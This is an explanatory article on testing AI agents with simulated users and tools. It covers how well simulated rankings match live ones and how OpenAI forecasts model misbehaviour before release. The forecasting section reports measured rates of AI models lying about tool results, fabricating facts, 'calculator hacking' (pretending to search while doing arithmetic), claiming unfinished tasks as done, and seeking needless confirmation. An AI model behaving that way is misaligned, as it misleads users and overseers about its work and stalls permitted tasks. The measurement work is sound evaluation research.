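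A simulated user can write convincingly and still make unrealistic decisions. Even if every annotator mistook it for a person, it could accept a room that the real employee would have rejected. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore separates three requirements: the agent should get similar scores with simulated and real users, the simulated population should behave like the real one, and each simulated user should keep the intentions of the person it represents.

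Google Research's *ConvApparel* trains a user simulator only on conversations with a good agent, then has it talk to a bad one. A faithful simulator should become frustrated and less satisfied, as people did. The test is useful because evaluators need to know how users would react to an agent they haven't used before.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prewritten conversations instead of a live simulator. Models wrote the conversations from patterns in real user logs, and people checked them. Users combine several requests in one message, leave out things they have already said and switch between tasks and chat. Each of the 256 conversations contains four tasks, and none of the 57 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, got all four right in more than 15% of conversations.

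That low score mostly reflects the requirement to solve four tasks in a row. The best model solved 61% of individual tasks, and 0.61⁴ is about 14%. The decline within conversations is more informative. The same model solved 78% of first tasks but only 50% of fourth tasks, where it had to work out more from what the user had said earlier.

People and graders can also disagree about what counts as success. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it marked as passes. Either can be wrong. Some τ-bench tasks have faulty answer keys, and the participants were role-playing, so they had less reason to notice a mistake in an order than they would if it were real.

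### When a clean test is better

Added noise can be as artificial as its absence. *Beyond Perfect APIs* had a language model judge which functions were likely to have each kind of trouble. AgentRobustBench's bug reports are better evidence that a problem occurs, but they don't show how often. To estimate the loss in real use, a tester has to multiply the drop Δ by the share f of runs that meet the problem:

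expected loss = f × Δ

If 2% of real calls fail and a failure lowers the agent's chance of success by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.6 points on tasks with a single call. On tasks with 20 calls, about 33% of runs have at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰), so the expected loss is about 10 points if each affected run has the same 30-point drop. Testers can measure the drop by making one call fail in every run, but they need data from real use to know how often failures occur.

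A clean environment also makes it easier to find out why an agent fails. In AgentCE-Bench, the tester can change the number of gaps or misleading options and keep everything else the same. If scores fall as misleading options increase, the agent has trouble with the rules that apply to the whole grid. In a noisy environment, the same result could come from a timeout or a confusing user. The clean version still separates models well, with average scores from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 74.7% for one with 27 billion parameters. It is also quick, whereas Yang, Song and colleagues estimate that the simulated user and tools take up 41% of the evaluation time in τ²-bench.

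How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose:

| Purpose | What has to be realistic |
|---|---|
| Checking that an update hasn't broken the agent | The tools' interface and rules |
| Measuring one skill, such as planning under constraints | The problem that requires the skill |
| Searching for dangerous behaviour | The situation, which must be possible but can be rare, and must not look like a test |
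| Estimating how often customers will get what they want | The mix of requests, records, failures and user behaviour |
| Deciding whether an agent may change records unsupervised | All of these, plus the rare failures that do the most harm |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated ranking is not a safe basis for choosing between them.

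## Whether rankings in simulation match live tools and production

A company that tests two meeting agents in simulation wants to know which one will do better with its employees. Checking whether simulation can predict this requires both simulated and live results for the same agents, which few researchers have published. The most direct evidence is a comparison of nine models on live and simulated tools, and two companies' simulated and live results for successive versions of a customer-service agent.

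### Three claims about a simulation

People who say that a simulation matches reality may mean any of these:

| Claim | What it would allow | How it could fail in the meeting world |
|---|---|---|
| Same order of agents | Choosing between agents | Simulated users state every detail at the start, which hides one agent's failure to ask |
| Same scores | Predicting how often an agent will succeed | Every agent scores 15 points higher because no call ever times out |
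| Same response to a change | Deciding whether a new prompt or model is an improvement | An instruction to check for a booking after a timeout helps the live agent but makes no difference in simulation |

A simulation can rank agents correctly even if every score is 15 points too high. A test that correctly ranks a small model below a large one may still be unable to tell whether a rewritten tool description helps, and developers often make small changes like that.

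Researchers usually summarise the match with one of three correlation coefficients, each of which ranges from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated from ranks instead of scores. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks.
- Kendall's τ compares agents two at a time. If C pairs are in the same order in both settings and D pairs are in opposite orders, τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

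None of them would detect the 15-point error.

*OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks with a language model playing the tools, compares agent rankings from two simulators. The order was the same for 24 of 28 pairs of agents, so Kendall's τ is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. The other four pairs were mid-ranked agents with similar scores. This compares one simulator with another, so it can't show that either matches real tools.

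### Nine models on live and simulated tools

In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,571 working tools from 276 live MCP servers and generated 50 long tasks that use them. They ran nine models on the live tools, then ran the same tasks with a "World Engine", in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the tools' responses. For each call, the engine received the tool's schema, a log of the session so far, and a handwritten card describing how tools of that type usually respond and fail.

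They report a Spearman correlation of 0.883 between the simulated ranking and the "real-execution ranking", and conclude that the engine can reliably replace live calls. But the paper contains more than one live ranking, and the text does not specify which one they used. One ranking covers only the first turn, when each model worked on the request without help. The main leaderboard covers the whole run, in which the same model also acted as a planner that divided the task into steps, checked progress and corrected the agent. The published scores give these ranks:

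| Model | Simulated | Live, first turn | Difference | Live, final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 | −3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 7 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 | +2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 | +2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 6 | +1 | 8 | −1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 7 | +1 | 6 | +2 |
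| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14 for the first turn and 48 for the final leaderboard:

First turn: ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (9 × 80) = 0.883

Final: ρ = 1 − (6 × 48) / (9 × 80) = 0.60

The first-turn figure matches the published one exactly, so Xi and colleagues probably used that ranking. If their simulated runs also stopped after one turn, the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence that the engine stays faithful over the long tasks C-World was designed for. If the simulated runs continued to the end, 0.60 is the more relevant figure.

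GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the gap between the two results, ranking third in simulation but seventh live. It did best on the first live turn, but by the second it often gave up on systematic work and invented tools that did not exist.

With only nine models, both correlations are very uncertain. The 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the first-turn correlation and −0.1 to 0.9 for the final one. GPT-4o mini also raises both correlations because it came last every time, as it would in almost any test of these models. Without it, they fall to 0.83 and 0.43.

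The models' scores matched less closely than their rankings. On a 10-point scale for completeness, the nine models averaged 6.6 in simulation and 3.5 at the end of the live runs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8.6 in simulation and 4.7 live. Some of this gap could come from differences in grading, but the simulated scores are not reliable forecasts of live ones.

### Failures injected into live runs

C-World's live tests also included deliberate failures. A program between the agent and the tools could return an error such as a timeout, alter or shorten a real response, or add new demands from the user partway through a task. In one run, it returned "404 Not Found" for a flight search, and the agent switched to another flight-search server. In another, it cut a company's financial statements from about 36,500 characters to 30,000.

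Xi and colleagues randomised when failures occurred but gave every model the same total number of each kind. Qwen3-235B averaged 11 calls per task and GPT-4o mini averaged 52, so the same number of failures would have affected a much larger share of Qwen3-235B's calls.

They also measured how often a failure was followed by a successful turn:

| Model | After a timeout | After a tool became unavailable | After an altered result |
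|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.3% | 89.3% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3% | 82.9% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.9% | 69.2% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7% | 55.9% | 55.1% |

Altered results were the hardest failures to recover from for only two of the five models in the table, though Xi and colleagues call them the hardest. The high figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 may overstate how well they recover, because an agent that never notices the altered result can carry on making successful calls, which would be counted as recovery. GPT-5.2 changed its plan after only 29.5% of altered results, compared with about 70% of the other two kinds of failure.

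The description of the ranking comparison leaves out whether the simulated runs had the same injected failures as the live runs. If they didn't, some of the difference between the simulated and final live rankings could reflect how well each model recovers from errors. A tester can avoid this problem by putting the same failure-injecting program in front of both the live and simulated tools.

### Four versions of a bank's agent

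In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real conversations with Card Delivery, an agent at the digital bank Nubank. It answers customers whose bank card hasn't arrived and can order a replacement. For each of four released versions of the agent, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. The simulator was Snowglobe, made by Guardrails AI, which employs two of the co-authors. Snowglobe plays the customer and also answers the agent's tool calls, without using a database.

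A language model then checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement card. The average failure rates were:

| Version | Simulated | Real | Simulated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 33.1% | 40.8% | | |
| V2 | 55.6% | 43.7% | +22.5 points | +2.9 points |
| V3 | 33.8% | 36.3% | −21.8 points | −7.4 points |
| V4 | 30.3% | 29.7% | −3.5 points | −6.6 points |

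Pearson's r is 0.74, and Kendall's τ is 0.67 because five of the six pairs are in the same order. Only V1 and V3 swap places. Their simulated scores are too close to separate, but real conversations with customers show a clear improvement of 4.5 points that the simulator did not detect.

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of all three updates' effects, but its estimates of their size were badly wrong. It greatly overstated the increase in V2's failure rate, which in reality had risen by only about three points.

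Four versions are too few to establish much about a correlation. Of the 24 ways to order them, four give a τ of at least 0.67, so a simulator that ranked versions at random would do this well one time in six. The Pearson correlation of 0.74 is also weak evidence. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so r would be 0.74 or more 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. Simulating more conversations would hardly narrow this interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of versions.

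The simulator's design seems to matter. When Alcobaça and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and the tools, the correlation (r) was −0.09, and V4, the version that performed best in reality, came last in the simulation.

The same model judge scored the real and simulated conversations, so its mistakes could raise the correlation. If it wrongly penalised a phrase that one version used often, that version would look worse in both settings. An earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), compared four of these checks with analysts' labels and found accuracies from 73% to 89%.

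The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. The median real customer sent 19 words in three messages, while the median simulated customer sent 111 words in six. Almost a quarter of real customers sent only one message, and a quarter of the simulated conversations reached the limit of eight.

Alcobaça and colleagues also had seven Nubank specialists read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with V4 and judge which were real. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, for an accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They saw only the dialogue, not the tool calls, so the test doesn't show whether the simulated tool results were realistic.

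### What Nubank's live tests confirm

Nubank then used Snowglobe to develop Card Management, which replaced Card Delivery and handles a wider range of requests. In simulation, the fifth version unnecessarily transferred customers to a human in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version and 34.0% for the two worst versions.

A live A/B test split customers between two agents, Card Management and Card Delivery. Card Management's self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human, was 4.9 points higher (95% range 4.1 to 5.7). Its net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.7 points higher (95% range 32.8 to 40.6).

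These results confirm that the new agent was a large improvement on the old one. They don't show that simulation identified the right version, because the simulation compared versions of Card Management with one another, while the live test compared Card Management with Card Delivery, a narrower agent. The first version might have beaten Card Delivery by just as much. To find out, Nubank would have to test the first and fifth versions against each other live. It would also have to release a few candidates it had rejected because of their simulation results, since the live results would look just as good if simulation had led it to reject good candidates.

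A later test is more informative because both sides ran Card Management. Alcobaça and colleagues simulated more than 16,000 conversations with 29 configurations of open-weight models, and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to replace GPT-5.2. In the live test, the self-service rate rose by 8.8 points and the net promoter score did not change significantly. Yet the simulation had given a mixed picture of the two models:

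| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right inputs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Replacing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving status information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

A simple average of the four rates would have favoured GPT-5.2, at 17.2% against 20.9%. The team saw the status failures as a weakness to fix and revised the prompt before the live test. The result is good evidence that simulation can help engineers find a promising candidate and its faults, but weaker evidence on whether a simulated score alone would have picked the winner.

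Gupta and colleagues had earlier plotted offline and live results for Card Delivery across versions V0 to V10. Versions that reduced offline failures more also gained more in net promoter score. The chart covers more versions than the simulator study, but the offline tests used real conversations, simulated ones or both. The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising variants before launch, so the chart leaves out any variants that the scores may have wrongly rejected.

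### A simulated delivery service and live satisfaction

*CARE* (2026) describes an agent that handles complaints for a food-delivery platform in seven regions. Its test environment is closer to a code-backed one than Nubank's is, because a separate system stores the state of orders and refunds and updates it by fixed rules. The simulated customer is given only the information a real one would have seen. If the system records a missing order as delivered, the customer can dispute that record only after the agent mentions it or the app displays it.

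The team tested six versions on the same 559 simulated cases. It measured how many cases each version completed correctly, then had a language model inspect the transcripts for faults. The combined score is the average of the success rate and the share of transcripts without a confirmed fault. The last column compares live customer satisfaction with that of GPT-5.4, which served other customers during the same period:

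| Version | Simulated success | Transcripts with a confirmed fault | Combined score | Live difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

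In these figures, the Spearman correlation with the live difference is 0.37 for simulated success and 0.83 for the combined score. One likely reason is that the success test ignores wording and politeness, which customers notice and the inspection covers. V5 scored 2.7 points below GPT-5.4 on simulated success, but customers were about equally satisfied with the two. Few customers left ratings, so the satisfaction comparison is imprecise. The published p-value implies a 95% range from V5 being roughly 3 points worse than GPT-5.4 to 6 points better.

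The 0.83 correlation is less impressive than it looks because a new version could replace the old one only if its combined score was at least as high. That score could therefore never fall from one version to the next, and any steady improvement in the live agent, whatever its cause, would produce a high correlation. The results for single updates are less consistent. V1 raised the combined score by 1.1 points while the live gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points, although sparse ratings could explain some of that. The paper warns against extrapolating from the simulation to satisfaction in production.

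### The missing test of database-backed environments

No published study seems to have run the same agents on the same tasks in both a generated database-backed environment and the live service it imitates. *CARE* comes closest, but its real customers' problems differed from the 559 simulated cases. Wang, Niu and colleagues compared their copied tools with the originals one call at a time, but did not compare agents' scores on the two.

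The paired studies of τ-bench changed only the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a single agent, so their results can't show whether simulated users change how agents rank.

An average score can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore divided τ-bench tasks into levels of difficulty and calculated a weighted average of the gaps:

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is the weight of that level. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and the agent succeeds on 40% of them with human users and 30% with simulated users. The other half are moderate, and the rates are 70% and 80%. Both averages are 55%, but the error is 10 points. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the actual results, with simulation underestimating agents on hard tasks and overestimating them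 on moderately difficult ones.

Part of that pattern could be regression to the mean. Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users. Some tasks will have landed in the hardest group through bad luck in those runs, and the agent would tend to do better on them with any other users.

Another weakness of ranking studies is that models often finish in a similar order even on different tasks. *SLS-Bench* (2026) tests how well models summarise invented system logs. Its ranking of 15 model configurations had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on o11y-bench, where agents investigate faults in a live installation of the monitoring software Grafana. The correlation with OpenRCA, which uses real production records, was 0.90. *SLS-Bench* presents these correlations as evidence that its scores predict performance on real data, and they are evidence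 that it predicts how models rank. But since the tasks differ, much of the agreement probably comes from the models' general ability. So even when a simulator and a real service are compared on matching tasks, a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces that service well.

### When users change what they ask for

Even an accurate simulation can disagree with a live test, because people adapt to the agent they get. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with two email-writing models, each serving 100 users who start with a routine request:

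| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts of routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts of difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Users whose second request is routine | 80 | 10 |
| Users whose second request is difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts on the second request | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The newer model's routine emails are more often excellent, which encourages users to trust it with harder ones. Because harder emails yield fewer usable drafts, an A/B test that counts usable drafts would favour the older model, even though the newer one is at least as good at both kinds of email and would do better in a test with fixed requests. OpenAI's forecasts from recorded conversations also keep the user's earlier messages fixed, so they can't account for users adapting their requests to the model in this way.

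Li shows that the two methods must agree on which model is better if that model's advantage on a fixed set of requests outweighs any effect of a change in the mix of requests. Developers can estimate both the advantage and the effect from past use before deciding whether they need a live test. Reporting success separately for each type of request would also show what happened in the email example.

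### Calibrating simulated runs with a few live ones

A tester who can afford a small number of live runs can use them to correct a large simulated test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots with a method called SureSim. It runs n tasks both live and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. If Y is a live result and f is the simulated result for the same task, the simplest version of the estimate is:

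estimated live score = (mean of f over the N extra tasks) + (mean of Y − f over the n paired tasks)

Suppose the meeting agent attempts 50 tasks in both settings and completes 31 live (62%) and 37 in simulation (74%). The simulation overstates the agent's success rate by 12 percentage points. If the agent then completes 78% of 1,000 further simulated tasks, subtracting those 12 points gives an estimate of 66% for live use.

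The gain in precision depends on whether the agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks in both settings. Suppose it succeeds in both on 29 of the 50 tasks, only live on 2, only in simulation on 8, and in neither on 11. The correlation between live and simulated results is then 0.57. The margin of error is 13.5 points for the live runs alone and 12.2 points for the combined estimate, which is about as precise as 61 live runs. A thousand simulations therefore add roughly as much precision as 11 more live runs.

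Multiplying the simulated results by a suitable weight can save more. With the best weight and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (σ² / n)(1 − r²)

Here σ² is the variance of the live results and r is the correlation across tasks, so the share of variance saved is r². Without a weight, and if live and simulated results vary equally, the share saved is 2r − 1:

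| Correlation across tasks | Saved with the best weight | Saved without a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | −40% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% |

A negative figure means that adding the simulations makes the estimate less precise than the live runs alone. Badithela and colleagues warn that estimating the weight from a small sample can produce confidence ranges that are too narrow, and SureSim does not use the weight.

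SureSim was tested on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them down elsewhere. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and real results, it saved over 25% of the real trials. With another robot policy and a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. When the second experiment was repeated without the hardest of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials. The robot did well from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. A meeting benchmark could lose its predictive value in the same way if all its tasks were about equally hard.

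These formulas use the correlation across tasks for a single agent, so a tester can't take it from a study that ranks agents. C-World's 0.883 doesn't measure whether a particular model failed the same tasks live and in simulation. Comparing two agents also requires paired runs for both, because a simulator may inflate one agent's score more than the other's.

Paired runs are scarce even in robotics, where the idea is well established. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, notes that developers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on the real equipment. For the meeting agent, paired runs would require a test account on the live service, with the same employees, rooms and bookings as the simulated database at the start of each task. The tester would also have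 to choose the live tasks at random, because a correction based only on tasks that are easy to undo might not hold for the rest.

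## Rebuilding tool responses from production logs to predict behaviour after release

A company that already has an agent in use can test the next version on real conversations instead of invented ones. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the current model, has the new model write the next response, and counts how often that response breaks a rule. This gives a forecast that OpenAI can check against real use after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation.

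Each of their forecasts covers a single response in a ChatGPT conversation. None involves a generated database or predicts whether an agent will complete a booking correctly. But this is a rare case in which the makers of a simulation used it to make many numerical predictions and then compared them with real use. A separate experiment by the same team extends the method to agents with tools.

### From old conversations to a forecast

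Suppose Y is the current model and X is the unreleased one. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps the conversation up to and including each message (the prefix) and removes everything after it.
2. **Regenerate.** X writes the next response to each prefix.
3. **Audit.** An automated search of the responses looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.
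4. **Forecast.** The team fixes the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, and a language model applies them to the responses.
5. **Compare.** After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with X.

The forecast for a category c is r(X → Y), the rate at which X's responses to Y's prefixes fall into c. If 30 of 200,000 regenerated responses misstate what a tool returned, the forecast for "lying about tools" is 15 per 100,000.

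Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. They excluded all business, API and coding traffic, and conversations with file attachments. The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

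In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of a single response did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted and real rates for 20 categories across three releases, giving 60 pairs. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

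Only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, and the other 40 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the results.

The correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts have a logarithmic correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. The previous model's real rates, which require no simulation at all, have a correlation of about 0.87. The two methods still disagree a good deal on individual categories, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

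| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this category was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

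Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they were better). The scoring rule gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories largely determine the average. The forecasts did better than the assumption on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts, by almost the same amount, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

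The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about the larger changes, but they can't tell before a release which categories will have them, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in disallowed content, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10, which narrows the simulation's lead from five cases to two.

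### Errors from the environment and from the sample

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because people's conversations have changed since the team collected its sample. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 also regenerate responses in its own later conversations. In their notation, the error for a category is the product of two ratios:

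forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulated environment on two samples of conversations, so it measures the effect of using older prefixes. The second compares simulated and real responses to the same model's traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be accurate even if older prefixes double it and the environment halves it.

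The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight there. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used in production, which they have since fixed.

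Later results suggest that the fix helped. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulated and actual rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 differ by a median factor of 1.2. This difference measures only the environment's error, because GPT-5.5 was regenerating responses in its own conversations. OpenAI had also made real forecasts for GPT-5.5 by regenerating the final responses in GPT-5.4 conversations, but it later changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the actual rates. OpenAI still uses the method, which appears in its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

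Predictions also depend on which conversations are sampled. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations would probably make predictions more accurate.

A sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The automated audit's one success so far is calculator hacking, which it would have found before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was common enough to be relatively easy to find.

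Outside testers can't see OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

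Deployment simulation gets harder when the new model calls tools. Suppose the old meeting agent searched for a room on Tuesday and the log shows that it found R3. The new agent starts by listing Monday's meetings instead, and the log has no response to that call. Sending the call to the live calendar would return today's data, and an unreleased agent with live access could also book or cancel meetings.

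Williams and colleagues tested a solution on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose runs for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 now redid the final turn, while another copy of GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls. The team gave this simulator four aids, each of which has a rough equivalent for the meeting agent:

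| Aid | How the simulator uses it | Equivalent for the meeting agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeats the recorded result of an identical call, or adapts the result of a similar one | The recorded search that found R3 |
| The codebase as it was at the time | Runs commands in an isolated copy and returns the real output | A copy of the booking database from that day |
| Past calls and responses from other conversations | Looks up what a tool's responses normally look like | Other `create_meeting` responses, including errors |
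| Read-only access to network services | Finds out what a request would probably have returned | A calendar account that can't book anything |

The original run also lets the simulator reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. These matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The original run is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the original one.

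The second aid lets the simulator run the code for many commands and return the result, as a code-backed environment does, instead of having a language model invent the response. The model matters most when the response depends on something outside the saved copy.

To test realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a conversation and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid tested on its own helped, and combining them helped more.

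The 11.6% is a useful control because it shows that the judge could recognise a poor simulation. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the aids removed most of the cues this judge relied on. A different judge might still find other cues, especially since GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and the team had tuned the two sets of instructions over eight rounds.

A win rate near 50% also doesn't show that the tool responses were correct, because a simulated `search_rooms` could list an occupied room as free and still look plausible to the judge. The average can also be near 50% when a few runs have serious problems. If the simulator fooled the judge half the time in 99% of runs and never in the other 1%, its win rate would be 49.5%.

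Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more useful for predicting behaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding runs with simulated tools, OpenAI found rates that were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues present the GPT-5.5 figures only as predictions, so their study doesn't establish how well the method forecasts a new coding agent's behaviour.

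### Recorded test doubles

Software teams have long used test doubles as a simpler way to replace a live service. A test double stands in for a real component, and a recorded test double returns responses saved from an earlier run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a common type, the mock, which has the same interface as the original but returns preset answers, so tests are fast and repeatable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes such tools for agents as still immature and lists reliable replay of past runs among the things developers need.

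The simplest test double returns recorded responses in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) points out that this fails if an agent swaps two harmless lookups. For example, if the recorded run called `list_meetings` first but the meeting agent now calls `search_rooms` first, it gets meetings instead of rooms. Song instead matches each call to a recorded response by the call's arguments and the current session state, regardless of order.

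Matching can't supply an answer that was never recorded. If the old agent only ever searched Tuesday, the double has no list of rooms for Wednesday. Lu and colleagues' Firefly refused about a third of calls for this reason. A recorded answer can also be wrong if the new agent changes the state differently. If the old agent booked R3 and then listed the meetings, the recorded list shows R3 even when the new agent has booked R2.

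*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recordings more narrowly, to check whether a code change would have prevented a past failure. It replays the recorded events up to a chosen point, then runs the new code. In one of its six examples, an agent misread a request for about $1,000 of stock as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay supplies the model's original mistaken call, and the test checks whether the repaired tool blocks it.

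A replay test must run part of the system live to detect changes in a tool's code. Chawla and Koul tested their method on 192 small changes to the repaired tools. It detected 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. A baseline that replayed everything detected none, because the tool's code never ran. Of the 141 changes their method missed, 110 could not have been detected with these recordings, since each recording contains only one input.

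*Chronicle* also stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer of the replayed calls than the recording contains, though it can miss a change in their order. Stopping is inconvenient, but the developer learns that the recording no longer applies. A model-based simulator would continue with an invented response, and its mistake might go unnoticed.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes using recordings to compare models as well, by giving a new model the exact tool results that an old one received and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. Vispute and Kadam have planned an evaluation of this method but have not run it. The method could show whether the new model interprets the same evidence differently, but not whether it would have looked for better evidence. Recorded tool results are therefore suitable for testing the code around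 a model, but testing which tool calls a new model chooses requires an environment that can respond to calls that were never recorded.

### Whether models can tell a simulation from real use

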